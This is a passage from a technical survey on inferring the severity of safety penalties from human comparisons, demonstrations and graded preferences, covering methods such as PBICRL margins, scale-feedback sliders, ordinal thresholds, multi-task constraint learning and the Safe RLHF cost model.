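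3. Compute the mean reward of each group under the inferred weights, and from these the gaps between groups.
4. Keep the set whose gaps come closest to the stated ratio.

Trying five values for each of three margins would take 125 runs of the sampler, which is feasible only because PBICRL does no planning.

Papadimitriou and Brown tested this on the point-mass task and on Fetch-Reach, where a simulated robot arm must reach a target without entering an orange or a red region.

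| | Point mass | Fetch-Reach |
|---|---|---|
| True orange penalty | 10 | 20 |
| True red penalty | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio of the bad–very bad gap to the good–bad gap | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Margin, good–bad | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin, bad–very bad | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Margin, good–very bad | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Papadimitriou and Brown report that tuning significantly improved the inferred weights in the point-mass task, where the inferred red penalty had been too small. In Fetch-Reach, the tuned weights also produced safer behaviour than those from plain Bayesian preference learning. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margins, because the plain method also lacks the on-off variables.

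The ratio between gaps differs from the ratio between penalties. In the point-mass task, the red penalty is ten times the orange one, but the stated ratio between the gaps is four. Ignoring differences in task reward, this happens if the very bad trajectories spend half as large a share of their steps in the red region as the bad ones spend in the orange. Red then lowers the mean reward five times as much as orange, so the second gap is four times the first. PBICRL can convert the gap ratio into a penalty ratio because it has the step counts. Under the same assumptions, a stated ratio of two would lead it to a red penalty six times the orange one.

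However, a ratio does not determine the overall scale. Penalties of 5 and 50, or of 20 and 200, would reproduce the four-to-one ratio as well as 10 and 100. The person could supply the scale by including the task in the comparison. If they judge that a violation is twice as bad as ten extra steps, and the living cost is 1, the penalty is 20.

Margins are also an awkward way to impose a ratio, because they control differences. On the 3-by-3 grid, if the total gap is fixed, the best-fitting first gap exceeds the second by the difference between their margins divided by β. A margin of 1 on the first comparison therefore splits a total of 3 into gaps of 2 and 1, as the person wanted. With a total of 30, the same margin gives 15.5 and 14.5, so the spacing is nearly equal again. Since the total can keep growing when the data are separated, margins that give the right ratio after one run of the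 sampler may give a different ratio after a longer run.

A more direct method would treat the stated ratio as a noisy observation and add it to the likelihood. The posterior would then include the uncertainty in "approximately four times". If the person could have meant anything from three to five, the red penalty in the simplified account would be between 8 and 12 times the orange one.

### Where the ratios came from

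In these two experiments, Papadimitriou and Brown calculated the ratios themselves instead of getting them from people. They used each simulated group's mean reward under the true weights, and kept the margins that gave gaps close to the real ones. This tuning gave the method correct information about severity, and its estimates of severity improved. The experiments are a useful check that the mechanism works, but they don't show that people can provide such ratios accurately. Neither the plain method nor PBICRL without margins received the same information, so the improvement doesn't show that the margin formula is better than other ways of using a ratio.

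The tuned margins also don't work as measurements of preference strength. If margins were reward gaps, the good–very bad margin would equal the sum of the other two. It does in Fetch-Reach, where 1.0 and 1.5 add up to 2.5. But in the point-mass task, the good–very bad margin is 6.0, more than twice the sum of the other two, 0.0 and 2.9.

### Recording strength with a slider

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, ask for the strength of each preference separately. The person sees two trajectories and moves a slider between −1 and 1, where 0 means no preference and either end means a strong one. In their model, the slider position is proportional to the reward gap until the gap reaches a fraction α of the largest possible gap, and stays at the end for larger gaps. The model then adds Gaussian noise and rounds the position to the nearest step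 on the slider.

A plain choice excludes only the weights that would reverse the preference. A slider position short of the end gives an equation in which the reward gap equals the position times an unknown constant for that person. Two such answers from the same person determine the ratio between the two gaps, which the person never has to state. If the slider is at 0.2 for one pair and 0.8 for another, the second gap is four times the first.

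Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice (first, second or about equal) in a driving simulation with ten features. They simulated 71 sets of preferences, each with four values of α. After 20 well-chosen questions, the cosine between the estimated and true weights averaged 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot had to bring a customer a drink. The slider again gave better predictions of held-out answers, but those answers were also slider positions, which may favour the slider. People did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher, and they found the slider harder to use and no more expressive. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulation, and suggest that such a high value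 may mean the model is inaccurate.

Noise of that size would be a serious problem when penalties differ greatly in severity. Suppose the largest gap is one step in the red region, worth 100, and α = 1. One step in the orange region, worth 10, then puts the slider at 0.1, a single notch in these studies. Ignoring the rounding, the person would have to answer about 200 such questions to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the orange penalty. A smaller α would move the orange answers away from zero, but the red answers would then be at the end of the slider, where they give only a lower limit on the red penalty.

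### Graded labels for language models

Developers of language models have tested margins on far more data. They use people's comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers to a prompt. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and graded how strongly they preferred it on a four-point scale. The developers subtracted a margin from the difference between the two scores, using PBICRL's formula with β = 1. They tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the model scored the annotator's choice higher.

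| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains are small and come mainly from the clearest pairs. The margins also split the scores into a high and a low group, more distinctly when the margins were large. Later training can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards, so the developers recommend work on calibration. A penalty inferred this way would have the same weakness, because its size would partly reflect the designer's choice between margins of 1 and 3.

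Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it improved results less once there was more data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that using the strength of preferences has not become standard practice. These results may not carry over to constraint inference. When many annotators make a million comparisons, they disagree more often about close pairs, so plain choices already contain information about the size of the gaps. A few hundred trajectories sorted perfectly by one person contain no such disagreements.

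A grade can also enter the training loss as a multiplier. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the loss for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, so that a strong preference counts as several weak ones. A reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on a standard test, compared with 91.5 for both the margin and the plain loss. When the model is learning a penalty, a strong preference adds evidence that the penalty is positive if it enters as a multiplier, and evidence that the penalty is large if it enters as a margin. In the 100-answer example, multiplying the loss by 3 is equivalent to having 300 answers, and it raises the MAP estimate from 7.2 to 8.2, compared with 9.9 for a margin of 3.

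### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that both methods rely on numbers chosen by hand and have no model of how people assign grades. They use ordinal regression, in which each grade covers an interval of reward gaps and the model learns the boundaries from the data. If s is the reward gap and a grade runs from ζ₁ to ζ₂, its probability is

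σ(s − ζ₁) − σ(s − ζ₂)

The first term is the margin formula with m = ζ₁. The formula therefore gives the probability that the person chooses this grade or a stronger one, but doesn't account for their not choosing a stronger one.

The second term can set the upper limit that separated comparisons lack. Suppose all 100 answers are "better" rather than "much better", and this person uses "better" for gaps between 2 and 6. The likelihood then peaks at a penalty of 4, with an approximate 95% interval from 3.6 to 4.4, even though the person never preferred a violation. If the person used "better" for gaps between 4 and 12, the peak would be at 8, so the estimate depends on knowing which gaps the person calls "better". A researcher could find out by having the same person grade pairs of clean trajectories that differ only by a known delay. The known task reward would calibrate the grades, and the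 person's answers would determine the severity of the violation. The highest grade has no upper boundary, so if the person always graded the violation "much worse", the answers would still give only a lower bound on its penalty.

Without such calibration, learning the boundaries doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. The penalty they add on the squared boundaries to obtain a finite solution therefore sets the scale.

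The experiments covered three language models and two datasets with graded comparisons. On RewardBench, one of two benchmarks, the main version of the method beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied in the sixth. It also predicted the strength of preferences better. On 448 held-out comparisons, it gave the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. A model trained with the margin loss reached 16.1% and 48.7%, even with boundaries fitted to its scores. Shifting the training labels by one grade hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench, because the boundaries moved to compensate. This protects against annotators who grade too generously, but it also means that "much better" doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in reward unless something else sets that difference.

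### Adaptive margins

People may find it easier to compare two preferences by strength than to rate one. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. If A ≻ B is stronger than C ≻ D, the model's current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method in decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from qualitative judgements of differences.

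Chittepu and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters directly on such comparisons, with labels derived from other language models' scores. The trained model's reward gaps correlated with the score gaps at 0.36, compared with 0.34 when the score gaps themselves served as margins and 0.29 without margins. When GPT-4.1 provided the labels instead, the model's answers beat those of a version trained without margins 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a version trained with score-based margins. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the score gaps in 75% of the pairs on which it gave an answer. None of the labels in these experiments came from people.

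This kind of question helps measure severity when a researcher can't show a violation and a long detour in the same pair. A person can say whether crossing the orange region in one room is worse than a ten-step delay in another, which puts a limit on the penalty in units of delay. Comparisons among violations alone would rank the penalties without fixing their size. The gap for the strongest preference also has a lower limit but no upper one, because it only has to exceed the other gaps. Chittepu and colleagues had to cap the margins at a user-chosen value because training otherwise became unstable.

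Other methods calculate the margin without asking anyone. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model to adjust the training for each pair, and *APLOT* (2025) sets margins with optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing distributions. Li and colleagues use a dead zone in neural cost models to produce a long tail of high costs. These methods can improve training, but a margin calculated from the model's own scores adds no evidence about how bad the person thinks a violation is.

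### How consistently people judge strength

All these methods need judgements of strength that mean roughly the same thing from one day to the next. The evidence on this comes mainly from people judging text. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of the cases they had first graded "much better" and in 59% of those graded "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The test also counted only whether people chose the same answer, and they may have repeated the same grade less often.

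Annotators agree only moderately on the direction and strength of a preference. In the data of Wang and colleagues, three to five annotators graded each pair, and their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs whose grades still differed widely. That increase comes largely from selecting for agreement and doesn't make a single person's grade more reliable.

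Numerical ratings of harm, which are closer to judgements of severity, have similar problems. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of people's judgements and found that the annotators' inconsistency was systematically biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They also point to older experiments in which people chose one option but rated the other higher, so a slider and a plain choice may not measure the same preference.

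Sliders and grades at least collect many judgements, whose random errors partly cancel. PBICRL's tuning relies on a single ratio, so any error in that ratio directly changes the penalty. If a person who says four to one today might say two to one or eight to one next week, the red penalty in the simplified point-mass calculation could be anywhere from 60 to 180, even if the orange penalty is known to be 10.

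## Inferring the task reward and the penalties together

Most of the estimates so far measured penalties against a task reward that the designer already knew. But designers often don't know the task reward, and then behaviour reflects only the combined effect of rules and tastes, as with the driver who never turns down a certain street.

### What one task can determine

In an earlier example, a person chose ten times between crossing the orange region and taking a detour that lowered the reward by 4 units, and crossed once. With β = 1, that record gave a penalty of 6.2, assuming the region had no value of its own. Now suppose the region may also have some attraction v, such as a smoother floor, which the designer can't measure. Each choice then depends only on the net loss from crossing, p − v, which the record puts at 6.2. The record is equally likely under a penalty of 6.2 with no attraction,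 a penalty of 20 with an attraction of 13.8, or no penalty and a dislike of the floor worth 6.2 units. More choices of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the net loss but would not separate the penalty from the attraction.

The split therefore comes from the prior. Suppose p and v have independent normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations s_p and s_v. Once the net loss is known to be 6.2, the posterior mean of the penalty is

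6.2 × s_p² / (s_p² + s_v²)

If both standard deviations are 10, the mean penalty is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 7.1 that more data cannot reduce. If the designer is fairly sure that the region has little attraction and sets s_v to 2, the mean rises to 6.0 and the standard deviation falls to 2.0. Treating the task reward as known is equivalent to setting s_v to zero, which assigns the whole 6.2 to the penalty.

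The split between reward and penalty matters only once the task changes, as with the unmeasured floor in an earlier example. If the penalty is 20, a robot that gains nothing from a smooth floor should accept detours of up to 20 units, but a robot using the old net loss would accept only detours of up to 6.2.

### The formal results

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a closely related case in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They take the constraint costs and budgets as known and infer the reward, which reverses the usual set-up of constraint inference. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. The expert follows a softmax with β = 1 but may take the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the limit the expert would take it 88% of the time, so the limit binds and the expert takes it 75% of the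 time.

An analyst who doesn't know about the limit infers a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, because a softmax with that difference produces 75%. This is the true difference of 2 minus a Lagrange multiplier of 0.9. An analyst who knows the limit learns only that the reward difference is at least 1.1, because any such difference would have produced the same behaviour. If the analyst knows that a limit exists but not its value, any combination in which the reward difference exceeds the penalty by 1.1 fits equally well.

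For general decision processes, they start from an expert whose policy is a softmax of this kind and is under no binding constraint. Its behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, a change that adds η(s) − γE[η(s′)] to the reward in each state s, where s′ is the next state and η is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, so no policy gains from the change. When constraints bind, the ambiguity is larger. If the behaviour is optimal for a reward r, it is also optimal for

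r(s, a) + η(s) − γE[η(s′)] + Σ_i ξ_i c_i(s, a), with every ξ_i ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the cost functions of the binding constraints. A constraint that doesn't bind adds no term, since it didn't influence the behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then ask when a learned reward still gives the right behaviour after the dynamics change slightly and the budgets change by any amount. They prove that this requires knowing the true reward up to an added constant, which is impossible if the reward may be any function of state and action. Knowing it this precisely becomes possible if the designer restricts the reward to a few features and no combination of those features can reproduce a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. In the example above, the task features must not be able to express "being in the orange region". A designer who knows the dynamics and the costs can check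 this condition before collecting any data.

They tested the condition on a grid of 36 cells, two of which gave a reward of 0.5. The expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. One version of the reward had a weight for each of the 20 boundary cells and met the condition, while the other had a weight for every cell and did not meet it. The algorithms received the expert's exact visit frequencies, so there was no sampling error. The table shows how far the learned policy fell short of the expert's objective, which is average reward plus a bonus for randomness.

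| Inference | Shortfall under the same limits | Shortfall after lifting the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits known, 20 weights | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Limits known, 36 weights | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Limits ignored, 20 weights | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, 36 weights | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The reward had 36 weights and was learned without information about the limits, so it was flexible enough to fit the constraints' effects. It reproduced the expert's behaviour quite well under the original limits but did worst of all once they were removed.

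### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

One remedy is to collect data in which the task features and the violations vary separately. Demonstrators rarely provide such data, but a researcher can do so by choosing which recordings to show. If the smooth floor and the orange region coincide in the building where the person works, the researcher can show recordings from elsewhere of smooth floors with no orange and of orange regions with rough floors.

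Demonstrations and comparisons depend on the same weights w, which now include both the task weights and the penalties. If the data are independent given the weights, the posterior is a product:

P(w | D, Q) ∝ P(w) × Π exp(β_D R(τ; w)) / Z(w) × Π σ(β_Q [R(τ_i; w) − R(τ_j; w)])

The first product runs over the demonstrations D, and the second over the comparisons Q in which the person preferred τ_i to τ_j. Z(w) sums exp(β_D R) over the feasible trajectories, as before. The two rationality parameters differ because steering a robot arm well is harder than recognising a good recording.

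In the earlier example of twenty comparisons, the person chose a detour that lowered the reward by 4 in ten, and chose to cross rather than take a detour that lowered it by 10 in the other ten. Suppose the person now demonstrates the ten short detours instead of choosing them in comparisons. The table keeps β_Q at 1 and varies the trust in the demonstrations.

| β_D | Most likely penalty | Approximate 95% interval |
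|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.1 to 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 to 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 5.4 | −13 to 8.7 |

The upper limit barely changes. At β_D = 0.02 the lower limit is almost gone, and ten careful detours no longer rule out that the person likes the orange region.

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called DemPref that uses this combination, parts of which Palan and colleagues had published in 2019. The demonstrations give an initial belief about the weights, and the robot then asks for comparisons to refine it. In most of the experiments β_D was 0.02 and the comparisons had the equivalent of β_Q = 1, the same fifty-fold ratio as in the last row of the table. For perfect simulated demonstrations, β_D was 0.2.

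Their printed formula for the initial belief also omits the denominator, Z(w). As in Scobee and Sastry's method, a clean demonstration provides evidence about a constraint only through Z(w), so without it the demonstration doesn't support any penalty over another.

In simulation, DemPref with one demonstration and ten comparisons matched the true weights as closely as comparisons alone did after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. With the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give in that task, so the extra ones concentrated the initial belief further from the true weights. The same demonstrations and answers give the same posterior in any order, so starting with demonstrations helps because it allows better questions to be chosen afterwards.

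Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems: Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred that system, although they didn't find it significantly easier to use. In several cases IRL had learned too severe a penalty, giving too much weight to avoiding the block, and when a test placed the block closer to the robot, the arm didn't even try to reach the goal. One would expect this error when the demonstrations never show an acceptable risk. However, the two systems differed in the amount of data as well as the kind, and the study had no true penalties to check the estimates against.

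Comparisons can show which feature affects a person's preference, but not why. If a person prefers rough grey floors to rough orange ones, the weight on orange is negative, but orange floors may be against a rule or the person may just dislike them. Asking separately which trajectory is safer, as in Safe RLHF for language models, can address this difference directly.

### Several tasks under the same rule

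A rule against breaking plates applies whether someone is making toast or washing up. Observing several tasks might reveal such a shared penalty, but only with some further assumption. Suppose the same person does three tasks, the attraction of the orange region differs between them, and the net losses from crossing it are 6.2, 2.2 and 9.2. A penalty of 10 fits these numbers, with attractions of 3.8, 7.8 and 0.8. A penalty of 12 fits just as well if every attraction is 2 units higher. Without a further assumption, adding tasks does not determine the penalty, because each new net loss comes with a new unknown attraction.

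Knowing the region's attraction in a single task would be enough to determine the penalty. If the region has no attraction in the third task, for example, the penalty is 9.2. Alternatively, one can assume that the attractions average zero across tasks and estimate the penalty as the mean net loss, 5.9. If the attractions have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of this estimate is 2.3 with three tasks and 1.3 with ten. The estimate is too low if nearly every task makes the region attractive.

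Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, avoid the problem by taking the reward of every task as known. They use several tasks for a different purpose, to stop the algorithm from forbidding everything that an expert happened not to do. Their method repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much task reward as it can under the current constraint.
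2. Choose a new cost function, one that assigns high cost to what the trained policies did and low cost to what the experts did, pooled over all tasks.

A cell that no expert entered in one task loses its cost if an expert crosses it in another.

They also prove when the demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely. If the limit on expected cost is zero, this requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be able to earn more reward by exceeding the limit, and no expert's visit frequencies may be a mixture of the others'. A 9-by-9 grid with four actions would need 324 experts. Even then, the cost function is unique only up to scaling, so the data determine the ratio between two states' costs but not how much reward a given cost is worth. Kim, Swamy and colleagues regard full identification as too strong a goal. They show that a learner needs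 far less to be safe on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but also with the square of the trajectory length.

Their main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but received a penalty of 1 for each step it spent inside them. A network trained on one of ten tasks predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training ten networks separately and then averaging their outputs, or taking the maximum, also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered the walls approximately. The test measured how well the networks located the walls, and every wall had the same penalty.

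Lindner and colleagues do not assume that the rewards are known in *Learning safety constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards* (2023). They treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe and let the learner use only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. This is safe because expected cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state. If two demonstrated policies have average costs of 0.1 and 0.3, choosing between them by a coin toss before each run has an average cost of 0.2. If both policies respect the budget, so does the mixture, whatever the cost function is and whatever rewards the experts were pursuing. Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that a learner that can only replay old behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. The approach also yields no penalties, because it doesn't distinguish unsafe behaviour from safe behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

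### Structure that keeps goals and constraints apart

A designer can also restrict the form of the task reward so that it can't take over the role of a constraint. Park and colleagues did this in 2020 with constraint-based Bayesian nonparametric IRL, which models a demonstration as a sequence of subtasks, each with a goal and a set of constraints that apply only during that subtask. The prior doesn't fix the number of subtasks, so a longer or more complicated demonstration can have more. For example, a person carrying a full cup may first move to the table while keeping the cup level, and then put it down, when the angle matters less.

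In such a model, the goals explain where each stretch of movement ends, and the constraints explain why the path there is indirect. The 20-weight reward in the grid experiment worked for a similar reason. But the model can't represent a person taking an indirect path for pleasure, so it attributes such a path to a constraint.

### People with different goals

Demonstrators who want different things can play the same part as different tasks. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that several types of expert share a set of forbidden states but have different reward weights, and that nobody has recorded which expert is of which type. The algorithm repeats three steps:

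1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's reward weights with the maximum-entropy gradient, counting every trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Add forbidden states with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's, scored on all the data together, until the improvement in likelihood falls below a threshold.

In their experiments, one type of expert liked walking on grass and the other on rocks, while water was forbidden to both. The experts who liked grass avoided rocks, but the others crossed them, so the combined data showed that rocks weren't forbidden.

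On a 5-by-5 grid, the new algorithm inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027. The error was 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method, both of which assume a known reward and a single type of expert. The clustering contributed little to this improvement. In a separate test over 50 data sets, the new algorithm's error was 0.023 with two types of expert and 0.027 with one, a small difference given standard deviations above 0.03. Much of the gain over the older methods may come from learning the reward weights instead of fixing them in advance.

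The experiments also reproduce the ambiguity between rewards and constraints. The learned weight on water was negative for both types of expert, so either that weight or a constraint could explain why nobody walked through it. The method forbids a tile only if doing so raises the average log-likelihood by more than a threshold, which was 0.05 in the test with 50 data sets. If the learned weights still leave a 10% chance of a route through a water tile, forbidding the tile gains 0.105, which exceeds the threshold. If they leave only a 2% chance, the gain is 0.02, and the tile counts as disliked rather than forbidden. Shah and colleagues call the threshold arguably the most critical setting and cite a suggested range from 0.01 to 2. Their method finds only hard constraints, and it can still infer one from a dislike that all experts share.

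### People with different skill

Demonstrators may also share a goal but differ in skill. The usual response is to give each one a separate β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an upper bound ε, for each demonstrator, on how much reward their behaviour loses compared with the best possible. It keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds.

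For simplicity, suppose the task reward is known and the only penalty is for crossing a region. One person takes a detour that lowers the reward by 4, and another crosses the region to avoid a detour that would lower it by 10. If each person's choice is at most 1 unit worse than their best option, the first choice implies a penalty of at least 3 and the second a penalty of at most 11. More demonstrators can only narrow this range or leave it unchanged. If the bound is 3 units instead of 1, the range widens to between 1 and 13.

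Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that their set can approach the right answer even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrations are varied enough. They also construct data sets on which the set's error shrinks towards zero, while maximum entropy with a separate β for each demonstrator and a Bradley-Terry model of ranked demonstrations both keep a fixed error. The guarantee depends on correct bounds. A bound too small for a clumsy demonstrator can exclude the true penalty, and a loose bound leaves a wide range of possible penalties.

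### Preferences from a crowd

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) extends the idea of a shared rule to comparisons. Each user's reward is the sum of a personal part, which depends on a hidden user type, and a shared part that subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe step. The data set contains only the users' overall preferences, with no labels for user type or safety.

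If K is large enough, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Let M be the largest personal reward per step, positive or negative, and L the number of steps. The personal part of a trajectory's total then lies between −LM and LM, so it can favour the unsafe trajectory by at most 2LM. One unsafe step outweighs this whenever

K > 2LM

Under this condition, a single reward model trained on unlimited preferences from the whole crowd also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For 20 steps and personal rewards of up to 1 per step, K must exceed 40. A penalty of 10 would be too small, because some users might accept a violation to achieve their own goals. The condition therefore suits serious rules. Since the rankings of safe and unsafe trajectories don't overlap for those rules, the preferences set only a lower limit on K.

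The same reward model also absorbs personal goals, especially those of users who contribute most of the data. Lin and Brown prove that if one type supplies a large enough share of the preferences, the learned ranking is identical to that type's ranking. For a set of T trajectories, a share above

(T − 1)/(N + T)

is sufficient. N depends on the pairs that users disagree about: it is the smallest number of other trajectories that lie between the two members of such a pair in the dominant type's ranking. This threshold is never below one half. With 100 trajectories and two types that contribute data in a ratio of 10 to 1, the larger type dictates the whole ranking if at least nine trajectories lie between the members of every disputed pair.

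A designer who adds such a reward to a new task's reward therefore adds the majority's goals along with the safety rule. Lin and Brown instead learn a collection of skills, each a policy that suits one kind of user, and use only the new task's reward to train a higher-level policy that chooses a skill at each step. Since every skill reflects the shared rule, their combination should mostly follow it too.

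They tested this in six simulated control environments with preferences generated from known rewards. The table gives averages over the six, with task reward scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a method with access to the true safety signal scores 1. Safety cost is relative to a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the true safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
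| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Preferences about safety only, added to the task reward | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixed preferences, weighted equally with the task reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, trained with a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, trained directly from preferences | 0.92 | 0.02 |

When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based results changed by less than 0.02 on average, while the results from adding rewards worsened by at least 0.1. Randomly reversing some preferences made the skills less safe but hardly affected their task reward. The skill-based agent gave up more task reward for safety in a small test where the agent chose between two replies to a query and 80% of the preferences came from one type of user. It chose no harmful replies and scored 0.75 on the task, whereas an agent trained on the task alone scored 0.95 with a safety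 cost of 0.24.

The row for safety-only preferences is the most useful for measuring penalties. Having people judge safety separately removes the ambiguity, and a simple sum of rewards then works nearly as well as knowing the true safety signal. The skills make such labels unnecessary, but they don't produce a value of K, so a designer can't use them to compare a minor rule with a serious one.

### Whether constraints need their own algorithm

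If behaviour determines only the sum of reward and penalty, learning constraints may not need a special algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues (2024) found that their simpler procedure matched or outperformed dedicated methods, and they give a mathematical reason for its success. The usual approach searches for a cost function c and a multiplier λ and trains a policy on r − λc. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, then λc is itself an allowed cost function, so the search over λ is redundant and ordinary IRL can learn λc directly. The argument doesn't cover a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, because multiplying its outputs by 5, for example, can take them above 1.

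Hugessen and colleagues compared IRL with the maximum-entropy constraint method on the five simulated robot tasks from the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues, with five training runs per task. Their best version of IRL earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics, and its violation rate was significantly lower on three of the four. In the Half-Cheetah task with contaminated demonstrations, its advantage in reward was significant when 20% of the trajectories contained violations but not at 50% or 80%. They don't conclude that IRL is always better, because the two approaches used different algorithms to train their policies and results varied widely between runs.

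This finding is weaker evidence for ordinary IRL than it first appears, because their version is given the task reward r and infers only the penalty to subtract from it. It shows that a separate multiplier is unnecessary when the task reward is known, but not how to divide an unknown sum into reward and penalty. The tests also evaluated policies in the same settings where the constraints were learned, and such results may not carry over to other settings. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid experiment, the 36-weight reward that ignored the limits nearly matched the expert until the limits changed.

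The learned cost also does not measure how severe a violation is. Hugessen and colleagues' best version penalises large costs in states that the expert visits but lets them grow freely everywhere else, which is where the violations are. They note that the result matches that of a dedicated method only up to a constant factor, and they propose transferring it to a new task as a constraint with a newly computed multiplier. Computing the multiplier requires a budget. If the experts never broke the rule, the natural budget is zero, so the constraint is hard in the new task regardless of how large a penalty those experts would have assigned to a violation.

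## Neural cost models trained on comparisons

The Bayesian methods estimate penalties for features that a designer has listed, such as orange and red regions. Nobody can list everything harmful that a chatbot might write, or every dangerous way to drive. Developers therefore train a neural network to output a cost for any answer or trajectory, without specifying which features matter.

Training produces a single set of network parameters, like a MAP estimate, rather than a posterior that would show which costs the data support well. Bayesian REX kept a posterior by freezing its network and sampling only the last 64 weights, but none of the methods in this section does that.

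The network's cost also needs a zero point, which comparisons can't provide because adding 5 to both costs leaves the difference between them unchanged. Listed features don't have this problem, since a trajectory without violations has a penalty of zero by definition. A limit on the network's average cost is meaningless without some other way to determine which costs are safe.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses labels to set the cost model's zero point. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Annotators label each answer safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They also compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often when these questions were separate, on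 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. If y₁ is the more harmful of two answers, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The two label terms are equivalent to comparisons with an imaginary answer of cost 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An answer with a cost of 3 therefore has a 95% probability, according to the model, of being unsafe.

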